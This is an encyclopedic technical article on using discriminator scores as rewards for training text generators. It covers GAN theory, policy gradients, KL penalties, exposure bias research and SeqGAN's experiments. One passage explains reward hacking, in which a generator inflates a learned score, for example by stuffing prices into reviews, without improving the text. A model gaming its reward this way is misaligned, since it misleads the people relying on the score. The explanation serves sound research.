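# Discriminator-based rewards in text generation and language model training

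## How a discriminator can serve as a reward for text

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Most language models learn this by imitation, through training that raises the probability they give to each next word of texts that people wrote. Since 2016, researchers have also tried training a second network, the discriminator, to tell the model's text from reference text written by ordinary writers, experts or a stronger "teacher" model. They use the discriminator's score as a reward for the model that writes, which is called the generator, or the policy when reinforcement learning trains it.

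A discriminator can be trained from examples of good text, so nobody has to define good text or collect ratings of it. Two problems have recurred, from the small recurrent networks of 2016 to the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Training is often unstable, and the generator can find ways to raise the score without improving the text. Both problems are much easier to understand with the mathematics, which is short.

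### Maximum likelihood and the two-player game

An autoregressive language model gives a probability to a whole text $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on the words before it:

$$g_\theta(x) = \prod_{t} g_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but this paragraph treats each token as a word. If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 at the start of a text, "cat" 0.02 after "The", and "slept" 0.05 after "The cat", then "The cat slept" has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this product as large as possible over the reference texts. In practice, that means minimising the sum of $-\log g_\theta(x_t \mid \dots)$ over their words. Practitioners call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning when the model has already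 had general training.

Maximum likelihood training is a hard baseline to beat. In their survey *Neural Text Generation*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) credited it with faster convergence and more robust training than the alternatives. Its best-known weakness is that the model learns to continue only reference texts, never text it generated itself. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias.

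The alternative comes from image generation, where Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. Write $p$ for the distribution of reference text, $g$ for the generator's distribution, and $D(x)$ for the discriminator's output, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that $x$ came from the reference set. The game is

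$$\min_{g} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The expression is large when the classifier gives reference texts values near 1 and generated texts values near 0, so the inner maximisation trains an ordinary two-class classifier. The generator's updates lower the expression by moving its output toward texts that the classifier cannot separate from the reference set. Training alternates between the two networks. The generated texts are the classifier's negative examples, and some later methods add other texts to them.

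### What the ideal discriminator computes

Hold the generator fixed and ask what $D$ would be if training went perfectly. A single text $x$ contributes $p(x)\log D(x) + g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the objective. The derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is $p(x)/D(x) - g(x)/(1-D(x))$, and setting it to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+g(x)}$$

The logit of a probability $D$ is $\log \frac{D}{1-D}$, the number a classifier computes before converting it to a probability. Since $1-D^*(x) = g(x)/(p(x)+g(x))$, the denominators cancel and the ideal discriminator's logit is $\log \frac{p(x)}{g(x)}$, the logarithm of the density ratio.

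Suppose a language has only two sentences, A and B. The reference texts use them equally often, but the generator produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36 for A and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83 for B. The corresponding logits are log(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.59 and log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61.

B scores higher than A, but it is not a better sentence. People write both equally often. The score measures how much the generator under-produces a text compared with the reference distribution, not the text's quality. The two are correlated when the generator is bad and most of what it over-produces is rubbish.

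Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $g$, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions. The objective reaches its minimum only when $g = p$, where $D^*$ is 1/2 everywhere. The accompanying convergence proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow noted in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the proof does not apply to real training, which adjusts the parameters of finite networks.

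### Getting the score back into the generator

When the generator makes images, it can be trained directly on the discriminator's output. An image is a grid of numbers, so one can compute how that output would change if a pixel were slightly brighter, and pass this information back through the generator to its parameters. This doesn't work for sampled words, because the generator picks each one from a fixed vocabulary. Yu, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *SeqGAN* (2016) that a "slight change" to a token makes little sense, because the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to it.

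Goodfellow listed three ways round the obstacle: the REINFORCE algorithm from reinforcement learning, a smooth approximation to sampling (the Gumbel-softmax), and a generator that outputs continuous word vectors for later decoding. In experiments by Lu and colleagues the smooth approximations gave text that was seldom readable. SeqGAN took REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient. It rests on an identity:

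$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g_\theta}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g_\theta}[\, r(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log g_\theta(x)\,]$$

Sample some texts, score each one, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its score $r(x)$. Nothing differentiates through the sampling or through the discriminator, which only has to supply a number. (How to share out a whole text's score among its words is a separate problem, and SeqGAN handled it with random completions of unfinished texts.)

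The gradient estimate is noisy, and the usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, a typical reward, from every score. Texts that score better than usual then become more likely, and texts that score worse become less likely. The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. In the two-sentence language, with the logit as reward, the generator's mean reward is −0.37. Relative to that baseline, A scores −0.22 and B scores +1.98. B makes up only a tenth of the samples, so these scores average to zero. But about one batch of ten in three contains no B, and so has no example of B to reinforce. The problem is far worse with real language, because most good texts never appear in any batch.

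GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this mean from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. With both steps, rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 become roughly −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) calls GRPO the dominant algorithm for teaching models to reason on problems with checkable answers, and uses it with a learned reward instead.

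A KL penalty usually goes with it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the penalty charges the generator for moving away from a fixed reference model, typically a copy of itself from before the reinforcement learning. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy has a closed form, which Cai and colleagues use in their derivation:

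$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

In the two-sentence language, the optimum depends strongly on $\beta$. Let the fixed model be the generator with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and let the reward be the ideal logit. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum is the reference distribution, (0.5, 0.5). With $\beta = 2$, it is (0.75, 0.25), which corrects only part of the generator's error. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is (0.1, 0.9), which favors B as strongly as the generator favored A. With no penalty, the optimum is to write B every time.

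### Covering every mode or settling on one

KL divergence is not symmetric, and its direction matters a lot for text. Maximum likelihood training minimises the forward KL, $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}$, which becomes huge if the generator gives almost no probability to something in the reference texts. The reverse KL, $\sum_x g(x)\log\frac{g(x)}{p(x)}$, becomes huge if the generator produces something the reference texts never contain.

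Suppose the reference texts consist of "she sleeps" and "they sleep" in equal numbers, and suppose the generator is so crude that it picks its subject and its verb independently. The forward KL is lowest when it picks each word half the time. It then covers both correct sentences, but half of its output is "she sleep" and "they sleeps". The reverse KL is infinite for any generator that ever writes those, so the best solution is to write "she sleeps" every time, or "they sleep" every time. The generator has lost half the language and makes no mistakes. (The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't choose between these two solutions: both come out at about 0.22.)

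In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) argue for adversarial training even where maximum likelihood is available, as it is for language models. Maximum likelihood pushes a model to cover all of its training data, and a model with too little capacity will then put much of its probability on nonsense between the separate clusters of typical text, called modes. On their account, adversarial training fills in as many modes as it can and gives up some diversity for samples that look real. This argument depends on the model being too small for its data, so its relevance to modern language models is less clear.

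In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of output, and its range can be much narrower than the divergence predicts. Goodfellow gave two reasons to doubt that the divergence is the cause. First, reverse KL favours as many modes as the model has capacity for, whereas collapsed generators use fewer. Second, generators whose adversarial objective approximates the forward KL also collapse. He suspected the training procedure instead. For text, Lu and colleagues point to the policy gradient, which keeps raising the probability of whichever words the discriminator currently scores highly until the generator imitates only a limited part of the reference distribution.

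### The same idea in imitation learning

Robotics researchers had been working on a closely related problem: inferring a reward that would explain an expert's observed behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). Text generation is easy to describe in the same terms, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action.

The maximum-entropy version assumes that the expert produces a behaviour $x$ with probability proportional to $\exp(r(x))$. When $r$ is fitted by maximum likelihood, the gradient is the average of $\nabla r$ over expert examples minus its average over samples from the policy that is optimal for the current $r$. Each update therefore raises the score of expert text and lowers the score of sampled text. Cai and colleagues derive the same rule for language models, with a factor of $1/\beta$ from the KL penalty, and in practice they sample from the current policy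 instead of the optimal one. Suppose the expert produces A and B with probability 0.5 each, while the current policy produces them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If each had a freely adjustable score, this approximate update would be proportional to 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 for A and 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 for B. The updates stop when the policy's frequencies match the expert's. Finn and colleagues proved that a standard algorithm of this family is equivalent to adversarial training with a particular form of discriminator.

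Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, questioned the need to recover an expert's reward when the goal is only to act like the expert. They showed that inferring a reward without constraints and then optimising a policy for it produces a policy whose distribution over states and actions exactly matches the expert's. An exact match is useless in practice because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most situations, which the policy could then never enter. Their method instead matches the distributions approximately, using a discriminator's output as the reward. In tests on simulated physical control, it beat the competing methods by a wide margin.

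The discriminator's output can be converted into a reward in several ways. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this step affects stability and that researchers have neglected it in favour of improving discriminators. The table applies five conversions to the two-sentence language.

| Reward | Sentence A | Sentence B | Where it comes from |
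|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.36 | 0.83 | SeqGAN |
| $\log D$ | −1.03 | −0.18 | a heuristic variant of adversarial imitation |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.44 | 1.79 | Ho and Ermon's method (Jensen–Shannon) |
| the logit, $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −0.59 | 1.61 | adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (reverse KL) |
| $D/(1-D)$ | 0.56 | 5.00 | the maximum likelihood gradient (forward KL) |

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the logit as the reward, and the average of this reward over the generator's samples is exactly minus the reverse KL. Goodfellow showed that weighting each generated sample by the density ratio, the reward in the bottom row, turns an average over the generator's texts into an average over the reference texts. With an ideal discriminator, this reward would therefore reproduce ordinary maximum likelihood training, but with more noise.

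All five conversions rank B above A, but they can lead to very different training. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a discriminator that gives "I have a pen." a probability of 0.99999, "I have pen a." $10^{-10}$, and "pen a pen pen I am." $10^{-20}$. The ranking is correct, but with $D$ as the reward, both bad sentences get practically zero, so a policy gradient cannot favour the less bad one. The logit scale separates them, with scores of about −23 and −46. These scores may not be reliable, however, as Goodfellow warns that deep networks tend toward extreme confidence even when they have the class right.

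### A reward that moves with the generator

The ideal score $\log(p/g)$ depends on the generator's own distribution $g$, so the correct score of a text changes whenever the generator becomes more or less likely to produce it. This is the main difference between a discriminator and a fixed measure of quality.

Suppose the generator trains against the discriminator from the example, which stays fixed. B scores higher than A, so the generator does best by writing only B. If the discriminator is then retrained on that generator, B's logit drops to −0.69 while A's grows without limit, and the generator switches back to A. Goodfellow explains mode collapse in these terms. The theory calls for a generator that does well against the best discriminator, but alternating updates can behave as if the generator were optimizing only against the current one, and the best response to any fixed discriminator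 is to produce only the output with the highest score. In a toy experiment that he reproduces from Metz and colleagues, the reference data form several clusters, and the generator produces one cluster at a time, cycling among them as the discriminator learns to reject each.

The discriminator needs regular retraining, which Yu and colleagues build into their algorithm. Because the discriminator keeps changing, a rising reward curve is weak evidence that the text is improving. One also cannot save the final discriminator and use it to train another model, a point that *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) makes about adversarial imitation in general. At perfect convergence, the ideal logit is zero for every text. A real discriminator close to that point gives essentially random scores, and Cai and colleagues report that in their experiments such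 scores led to high-variance, uninformative gradients and unstable training. GRPO would make this worse, because dividing by the standard deviation scales even tiny random differences up to the same range as large ones.

Finn and colleagues proposed a partial fix, which is to insert the known value of $g(x)$ into the discriminator, $D = \tilde p/(\tilde p + g)$, and train only $\tilde p$. This is possible because a language model can compute $g(x)$ for any text. The target for $\tilde p$ is then $p$, which in the example stays at 0.5 for both sentences even as the generator changes. They suggest that this may make training considerably more stable. However, $\tilde p$ has to model the whole distribution of reference text, not just its difference from the generator's.

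The formula for $D^*$ also leaves a gap on texts that neither source produces, where Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined. In practice, a network still assigns these texts a score, and a policy gradient pushes the generator toward whatever scores well. This leads to reward exploitation, or reward hacking, in which the generator raises the learned score without raising the quality that the score was meant to measure. Suppose the reference texts are restaurant reviews, and the discriminator has learned that they mention prices more often than the generated ones do. The generator can then get a high reward by putting a price in every sentence. Retraining the discriminator with the new texts as negatives would remove that reward but also shift every other score, while freezing it would keep the scores steady but continue to reward the added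 prices.

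## Exposure bias: the reason given for leaving maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood training is fast and stable, so researchers needed a good reason to replace it with a game between two networks. The reason they usually gave was exposure bias, a term that Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) defined in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The argument runs as follows:

1. In training, the model predicts each word from a prefix of reference text.
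2. When the model generates, the prefix consists of words that it chose itself.
3. An early mistake produces a prefix unlike any in the training data.
4. The model predicts badly from unfamiliar prefixes, so one mistake leads to more.

Maximum likelihood training and generation use different prefixes, but researchers disagree about how unfamiliar the model's own prefixes are and whether mistakes multiply. Training against a discriminator with a policy gradient removes the mismatch because the updates use texts that the generator sampled.

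### How fast errors could compound

Imitation learning has a precise version of this worry. Researchers there use the name behaviour cloning for copying an expert's recorded actions by supervised learning. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that maximum likelihood training of a language model is a case of it, and they borrow a bound from Ross and Bagnell. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per word on reference prefixes, $T$ the length of the text, and $E$ the total error when the model writes from its own prefixes. Then

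$$T\epsilon \le E \le T^2\epsilon$$

At the lower limit, mistakes don't spread. At the upper limit, the total grows with the square of the length.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a wrong word when all the earlier words are right, and that every word after its first mistake is also wrong. A 20-word text then contains 0.21 wrong words on average and a 200-word text contains 18.8, so a text ten times as long has about ninety times as many wrong words. If mistakes didn't spread, the averages would be 0.02 and 0.2.

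Errors approach the upper limit only if the model can't recover from a mistake. A car that leaves the road may have no way back, but a writer who picks an odd word can usually still finish the sentence. The limit also assumes that the error on any single word is at most 1. Arora and colleagues measure error with the KL divergence, which has no maximum, so the quadratic limit is a guide for their measure but isn't guaranteed to hold.

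### Three early remedies

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) fed the model some of its own words during training. Before each prediction, their algorithm randomly either keeps the real previous word or replaces it with one the model generated. At first it nearly always keeps the real word, and the share of the model's words rises during training. In image captioning, this raised BLEU, a score for overlap with human-written references, from 28.8 to 30.6, while using only the model's words from the start lowered it to 11.2. The method also contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition.

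Some of the gain may not have come from reducing exposure bias. When Bengio and colleagues used random words from the vocabulary as replacements, BLEU still rose to 29.2, although random words are not the mistakes the model makes. Scheduled sampling also helped on a parsing task with a small training set, but Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether it helped by reducing the mismatch or just by reducing overfitting.

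A deeper flaw is that the method changes the prefix but not the target. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the reference sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the target is still the fifth word of the reference, "walk", so the model learns to repeat the word.

Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling would not learn the true distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. He considers texts of two words. When the model's own sample replaces the first word, the second word of the reference is unrelated to it, so the best prediction is the overall frequency of second words. Scheduled sampling mixes this case with ordinary maximum likelihood, so its optimum lies between the true distribution and one in which the two words are independent.

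In the earlier example, the language consists of "she sleeps" and "they sleep" in equal numbers. If the algorithm replaces the first word half the time, the ideal model writes "sleeps" after "she" with probability 0.75 and "sleep" with probability 0.25. A quarter of its sentences are ungrammatical, whereas the same flexible model trained by maximum likelihood would get every sentence right. Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling had done well in competition partly because training stopped before it converged.

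He also doubted that exposure bias caused the strange sentences. Like Finn and colleagues a year later, he blamed the forward KL divergence, which maximum likelihood minimizes. That is also an argument for adversarial training, but it is unrelated to the prefixes the model sees during training.

Ranzato and colleagues' own remedy, MIXER, avoids fixed targets by rewarding whole texts. It begins with ordinary maximum likelihood training. It then keeps that loss for all but the last two or three words, which the model writes itself, and REINFORCE trains this ending with a reward for the finished text. The self-written part grows in stages until it covers the whole text. The gradual start was essential, because REINFORCE never converged from a random model. The reward was either BLEU or ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the output. Ranzato and colleagues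 report these test scores:

| Task | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

These gains don't isolate the effect of exposure bias either, because MIXER trains directly on the evaluation metric. In summarisation, the model trained on ROUGE scored higher on ROUGE than the maximum likelihood model but lower on BLEU (5.80 against 8.16).

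*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal et al., 2016) uses a discriminator that takes the generator's internal activations as input, rather than the text itself, and predicts whether the network was reading reference text or its own output. The generator trains by maximum likelihood while also learning to make its activations similar in both cases. Because activations are continuous, gradients can flow back through them without REINFORCE.

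Even here, Lamb and colleagues had to monitor the discriminator's accuracy. They ignored its gradient unless its accuracy was above 75%, and stopped training it when its accuracy passed 99%. On a character-level language task, the method improved the score from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character but took three times as long to train. At the word level it made no difference.

### Attempts to measure the effect

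He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the argument in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*). If a model writes badly because its own prefixes are unfamiliar, it should write much better after a human prefix. They took a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, gave it prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens written by either humans or the model, and scored the next 20 tokens. Human prefixes improved the score by less than 1% on every automatic measure. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the context. Neither gap clearly grew with prefix length.

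A second test measured how far a model's next-word predictions were from the true distribution. Since that distribution is unknown for real text, He and colleagues used one trained model as the true distribution and trained a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's predictions were at most 3% further from the true distribution on its own prefixes than on true ones. Shuffling the words of the true prefixes increased the distance by nearly 90%, so the test can detect the effect of a bad prefix. When models continued from a shuffled prefix, their text improved as they went on, whereas compounding errors would have made it worse.

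He and colleagues caution that a model that ignores its prefix altogether would pass their tests. ScratchGAN, an adversarially trained generator, mostly predicted better from its own prefixes than from true ones, yet its text was worse than text from a model trained with maximum likelihood, so low exposure bias evidently doesn't guarantee good text. They also point out that the forward KL already compares the reference distribution with the one the model samples from, so a model with a perfect fit would have no exposure bias, whatever prefixes it had trained on.

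Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring errors against the bound. They had the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, to a maximum length of 512 tokens. A fine-tuned GPT-2 stood in for the expert. They added up the KL divergence between the two models' predictions along the generated text and compared it with the divergence on human text. With ordinary sampling, the total was 39% above the level without compounding. When the model always chose the most probable word, the total was 61% above that level. They describe accumulated error as growing near-quadratically with length.

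The effect is present in these measurements but far smaller than the worst case. A 61% excess makes the total 1.61 times the lower limit, while the upper limit for a 500-token text is 500 times the lower limit.

The two studies measure related quantities, yet one reports 3% and the other 39%. Text length may be one reason for the gap, since He and colleagues never went much beyond 100 tokens and a slowly growing effect might show only in longer texts. He and colleagues also used bounded distances, whereas Arora and colleagues summed KL divergences, and a few wildly wrong predictions can dominate such a sum. Finally, Arora and colleagues' stand-in expert had itself learned from reference prefixes, so its predictions may be poor on the strange prefixes that matter most.

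Exposure bias may do more harm when the input is unfamiliar. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English translation models on medical texts and tested them on medical texts, law, IT, the Koran and subtitles. Some translations were hallucinations, meaning fluent English unrelated to the source, such as "Do not pass it" for "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"). Hallucinations made up 1–2% of the translations of medical texts and 33–35% of those on the other subjects.

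Wang and Sennrich then trained the models further with minimum risk training, which samples translations from the model and makes those with high BLEU scores more likely. Hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects fell to 26–29%. For the stronger of the two models, BLEU on those subjects rose from 11.2 to 12.0, but it hardly changed on medical texts.

To find out why, they compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. After the first few words, the two were about equally probable, so the model did not penalize the later words of a translation that had started wrongly. This supports the exposure bias explanation, but minimum risk training also replaces next-word prediction with a reward for whole translations, which could account for part of the improvement.

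None of this necessarily conflicts with the findings of He and colleagues, who measured average quality on familiar material. That average can stay almost the same while a particular kind of failure becomes common on other material.

### Does imitation really need the square of the length?

The quadratic bound takes the error per word as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how small the error becomes after maximum likelihood training on $n$ expert examples.

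Their proof rests on a simple observation. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and let the expert and the model act side by side. Until they first disagree, they face the same situations. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and a disagreement can cost at most the whole reward. Maximum likelihood fits the probability of entire sequences, which limits the chance of any disagreement regardless of the length. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

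$$\text{expert's reward} - \text{model's reward} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. If every word can earn one point, $R$ equals the length, and the loss grows in proportion to length instead of its square.

In the earlier example, with one error per thousand words, about 2% of the 20-word texts contain a mistake. For only 2% of 200-word texts to contain one, the error rate must be one in ten thousand. At that rate, even if the first mistake still spoils everything after it, a 200-word text has 2.0 wrong words on average, which is about ten times as many as a 20-word text has, rather than ninety times.

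The result requires that the model can match the expert exactly. Otherwise, the extra factor of length can come back. The candidate models must also share parameters across positions, as transformers do. Human writers don't always continue the same prefix in the same way, and for experts who vary like this, the number of examples needed can again grow with the square of the length. But Foster and colleagues prove that this is true of every imitation method, including those in which the expert corrects the model's own attempts.

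Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Longer tasks did not make the imitator noticeably worse in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. They did make it worse in a simple language task, closing brackets in the right order. The researchers attributed this to the longer task requiring a more complex expert.

Practice can still help in some cases. In one constructed two-step problem, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that practises can skip learning the first action and learn only the correction.

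### The argument returns with on-policy distillation

Exposure bias is again a popular motive, this time for on-policy distillation. In this method a student model writes texts, and a stronger teacher model supplies next-word probabilities at every point in them. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces the idea back to scheduled sampling and sequence-level training. The teacher also repairs the flaw in scheduled sampling. After "I took a walk" it can suggest a sensible continuation, where scheduled sampling could only offer the next word of the reference. Ranzato and colleagues had considered such an adviser generally intractable for text. (Where a teacher provides only its text and no probabilities, a discriminator can take over part of the job, as in generative adversarial distillation, or GAD.)

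*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) also derives the old bound, in which error grows quadratically with text length, for students that learn from the teacher's texts. The derivation assumes that the error per word stays fixed as the texts get longer, which Foster and colleagues' analysis puts in doubt.

On-policy training seems to work. *CV-OPD* (2026) credits an earlier method, GKD, with reducing the mismatch between training sequences and the student's own output, and *DistillLens* (2026) reports better results from on-policy methods than from fixed teacher texts, though training is slower. It is less clear that exposure bias is the reason, because the switch often changes the loss as well as the prefixes. In the version that *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, the student minimises the reverse KL. By Huszár's account, that alone would make the text look better. Isolating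 the effect of the prefixes would require comparing students whose training differs only in whether the teacher or the student wrote the prefixes.

Reducing exposure bias may not require sampling from the student. *DistillLens* trains on fixed texts and reports much lower exposure bias than standard distillation. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) also claims to reduce exposure bias without text generated by the student.

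## SeqGAN and the problem of passing a gradient through discrete words

MIXER trained a generator on whole texts of its own, but it needed a metric such as BLEU to reward them. A poem or a chatbot's reply may have no useful metric. Yu and colleagues instead used a discriminator in SeqGAN, which they believed was the first method to extend generative adversarial networks (GANs) to sequences of discrete tokens. Many later text GANs adopted its design and tests.

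SeqGAN's generator is an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the text so far. Its discriminator is a convolutional network that takes a finished text as input and outputs the score $D$.

### The training procedure

Training goes through these steps:

1. Train the generator by maximum likelihood until it converges.
2. Sample texts from the generator and train the discriminator to separate them from the reference texts.
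3. Sample a new text from the generator, word by word.
4. After each word, sample several ways of finishing the text, score each finished text with the discriminator, and average the scores.
5. Use these averages as rewards in a policy-gradient update of the generator.
6. After a set number of generator updates, sample new negatives, as many as there are reference texts, and retrain the discriminator. Return to step 3.

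The random completions in step 4 are called rollouts. SeqGAN needs them because its discriminator can only judge finished texts, while the generator needs to know which word helped or hurt. Yu and colleagues compare the situation to chess, where a move that loses a piece may still win the game. With $N$ rollouts, the estimated value of the $t$-th word in a text of $T$ words is

$$Q_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(x^{(n)}) \quad \text{for } t<T, \qquad Q_T = D(x)$$

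where each $x^{(n)}$ keeps the first $t$ words and samples the rest. With learning rate $\eta$, the generator's update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} Q_t\, \nabla_\theta \log g_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the generator writes "they sleeps soundly", and SeqGAN uses four rollouts per position. All the scores in this table are invented:

| Words kept | Scores of the finished texts | $Q_t$ |
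|---|---|---|
| they | they sleep soundly 0.9, they sleep late 0.8, they sleep here 0.6, they sleeps late 0.1 | 0.60 |
| they sleeps | they sleeps here 0.2, they sleeps here 0.2, they sleeps late 0.1, they sleeps soundly 0.1 | 0.15 |
| they sleeps soundly | 0.1 (already finished) | 0.10 |

The value drops sharply at "sleeps", where the mistake is. Without rollouts, all three words would get a reward of 0.1, although "they" is a good start.

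To compute the update for "sleeps", suppose that after "they" the generator chooses "sleep" with probability 0.75 and "sleeps" with probability 0.25. The derivative of $\log g(\text{sleeps})$ is +0.75 for the logit of "sleeps" and −0.75 for the logit of "sleep". Multiplying these by the reward of 0.15 and a learning rate of 1 gives logit changes of +0.11 and −0.11, which raise the probability of "sleeps" from 0.25 to 0.29.

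So the update has made the mistake more likely, because $D$ is always positive and any sampled word therefore becomes more probable. The direction is right only on average. The generator samples "sleep" three times as often as "sleeps" and receives a much larger reward each time, which pushes the probability of "sleeps" back down. The update from a single sample can easily point the wrong way, which is what high variance means in practice.

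Subtracting a baseline of 0.4 helps, because the reward for "sleeps" becomes −0.25 and its probability falls to 0.19. But "soundly" gets −0.30, a bigger penalty than the ungrammatical "sleeps". A better baseline is the value of the words that came before. "They" had a value of 0.60 and "they sleeps" 0.15, so "sleeps" gets 0.15 − 0.60 = −0.45 and "soundly" only 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05.

Rollouts take a lot of computation. With $N$ rollouts per position, a text of $T$ words requires sampling $N\,T(T-1)/2$ extra words. For a 20-word text with four rollouts per position, that is 760 extra words. In *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), which builds on SeqGAN, Che, Li and colleagues dropped all sentences longer than 35 words from one experiment because this kind of search takes so much computation.

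### The oracle test

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so Yu and colleagues built an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They filled an LSTM with random parameters and treated it as the true source of text, which they called the oracle. It produced 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens for training. Each trained generator then produced 100,000 sequences, and the oracle scored them by

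$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}[\log p(x)]$$

where $p$ is the oracle's own distribution. Lower is better. Maximum likelihood training minimises the same expression with $p$ and $g$ swapped, so the test measures something that the baseline wasn't trained for. The score also ignores diversity: as Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), a generator that repeats one very probable sequence would do extremely well.

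Random tokens scored 10.310, maximum likelihood 9.038 and scheduled sampling 8.985. REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward reached 8.946, and SeqGAN reached 8.736. Yu and colleagues found the differences from SeqGAN highly statistically significant, but they are small on the scale of the test. According to Nie, Narodytska and Patel in *RelGAN* (2019), the oracle's own sequences score 5.750, so SeqGAN closed about 9% of the gap between maximum likelihood and the oracle's score.

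Yu and colleagues also trained SeqGAN on 16,394 Chinese quatrains, 11,092 paragraphs of Barack Obama's speeches, and 695 folk tunes encoded as sequences of piano keys. They asked 70 experts whether each of 60 poems came from a person or a machine.

| Task | Measure | Maximum likelihood | SeqGAN | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Share judged human | 0.417 | 0.536 | 0.601 |
| Poems | BLEU-2 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.746 |
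| Speeches | BLEU-3 | 0.519 | 0.556 | – |
| Speeches | BLEU-4 | 0.416 | 0.427 | – |
| Music | BLEU-4 | 0.921 | 0.941 | – |
| Music | Squared error (lower is better) | 22.38 | 20.62 | – |

The number after BLEU is the length of the word sequences it compares. Here the references are the entire test set, so a generated text scores well if its short sequences appear anywhere in that set.

The expert judgements are the strongest evidence in the table, since they don't depend on BLEU. The automatic scores have been less consistent. Lu and colleagues, from the same research group, measured a BLEU-4 of 0.178 for SeqGAN and 0.249 for maximum likelihood on a set of news sentences. Nie and colleagues reported 0.261 for SeqGAN and 0.240 for maximum likelihood on a slightly different selection from the same source. Since SeqGAN's advantage changes sign between two versions of one dataset, it is probably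 not very large.

### How often to retrain the discriminator

SeqGAN's results on the oracle test depended heavily on the training schedule. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times between retrainings of the discriminator, the score improved quickly at first. But learning then became unstable, because the discriminator lagged behind the generator and gave misleading rewards. Training the discriminator for more epochs (passes through the data) reduced the instability, and updating the generator only once before each retraining made learning stable.

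SeqGAN got better results overall, and training remained stable, when the discriminator was retrained on several new sets of negatives each time. The reference texts are limited, but the generator can produce unlimited negatives.

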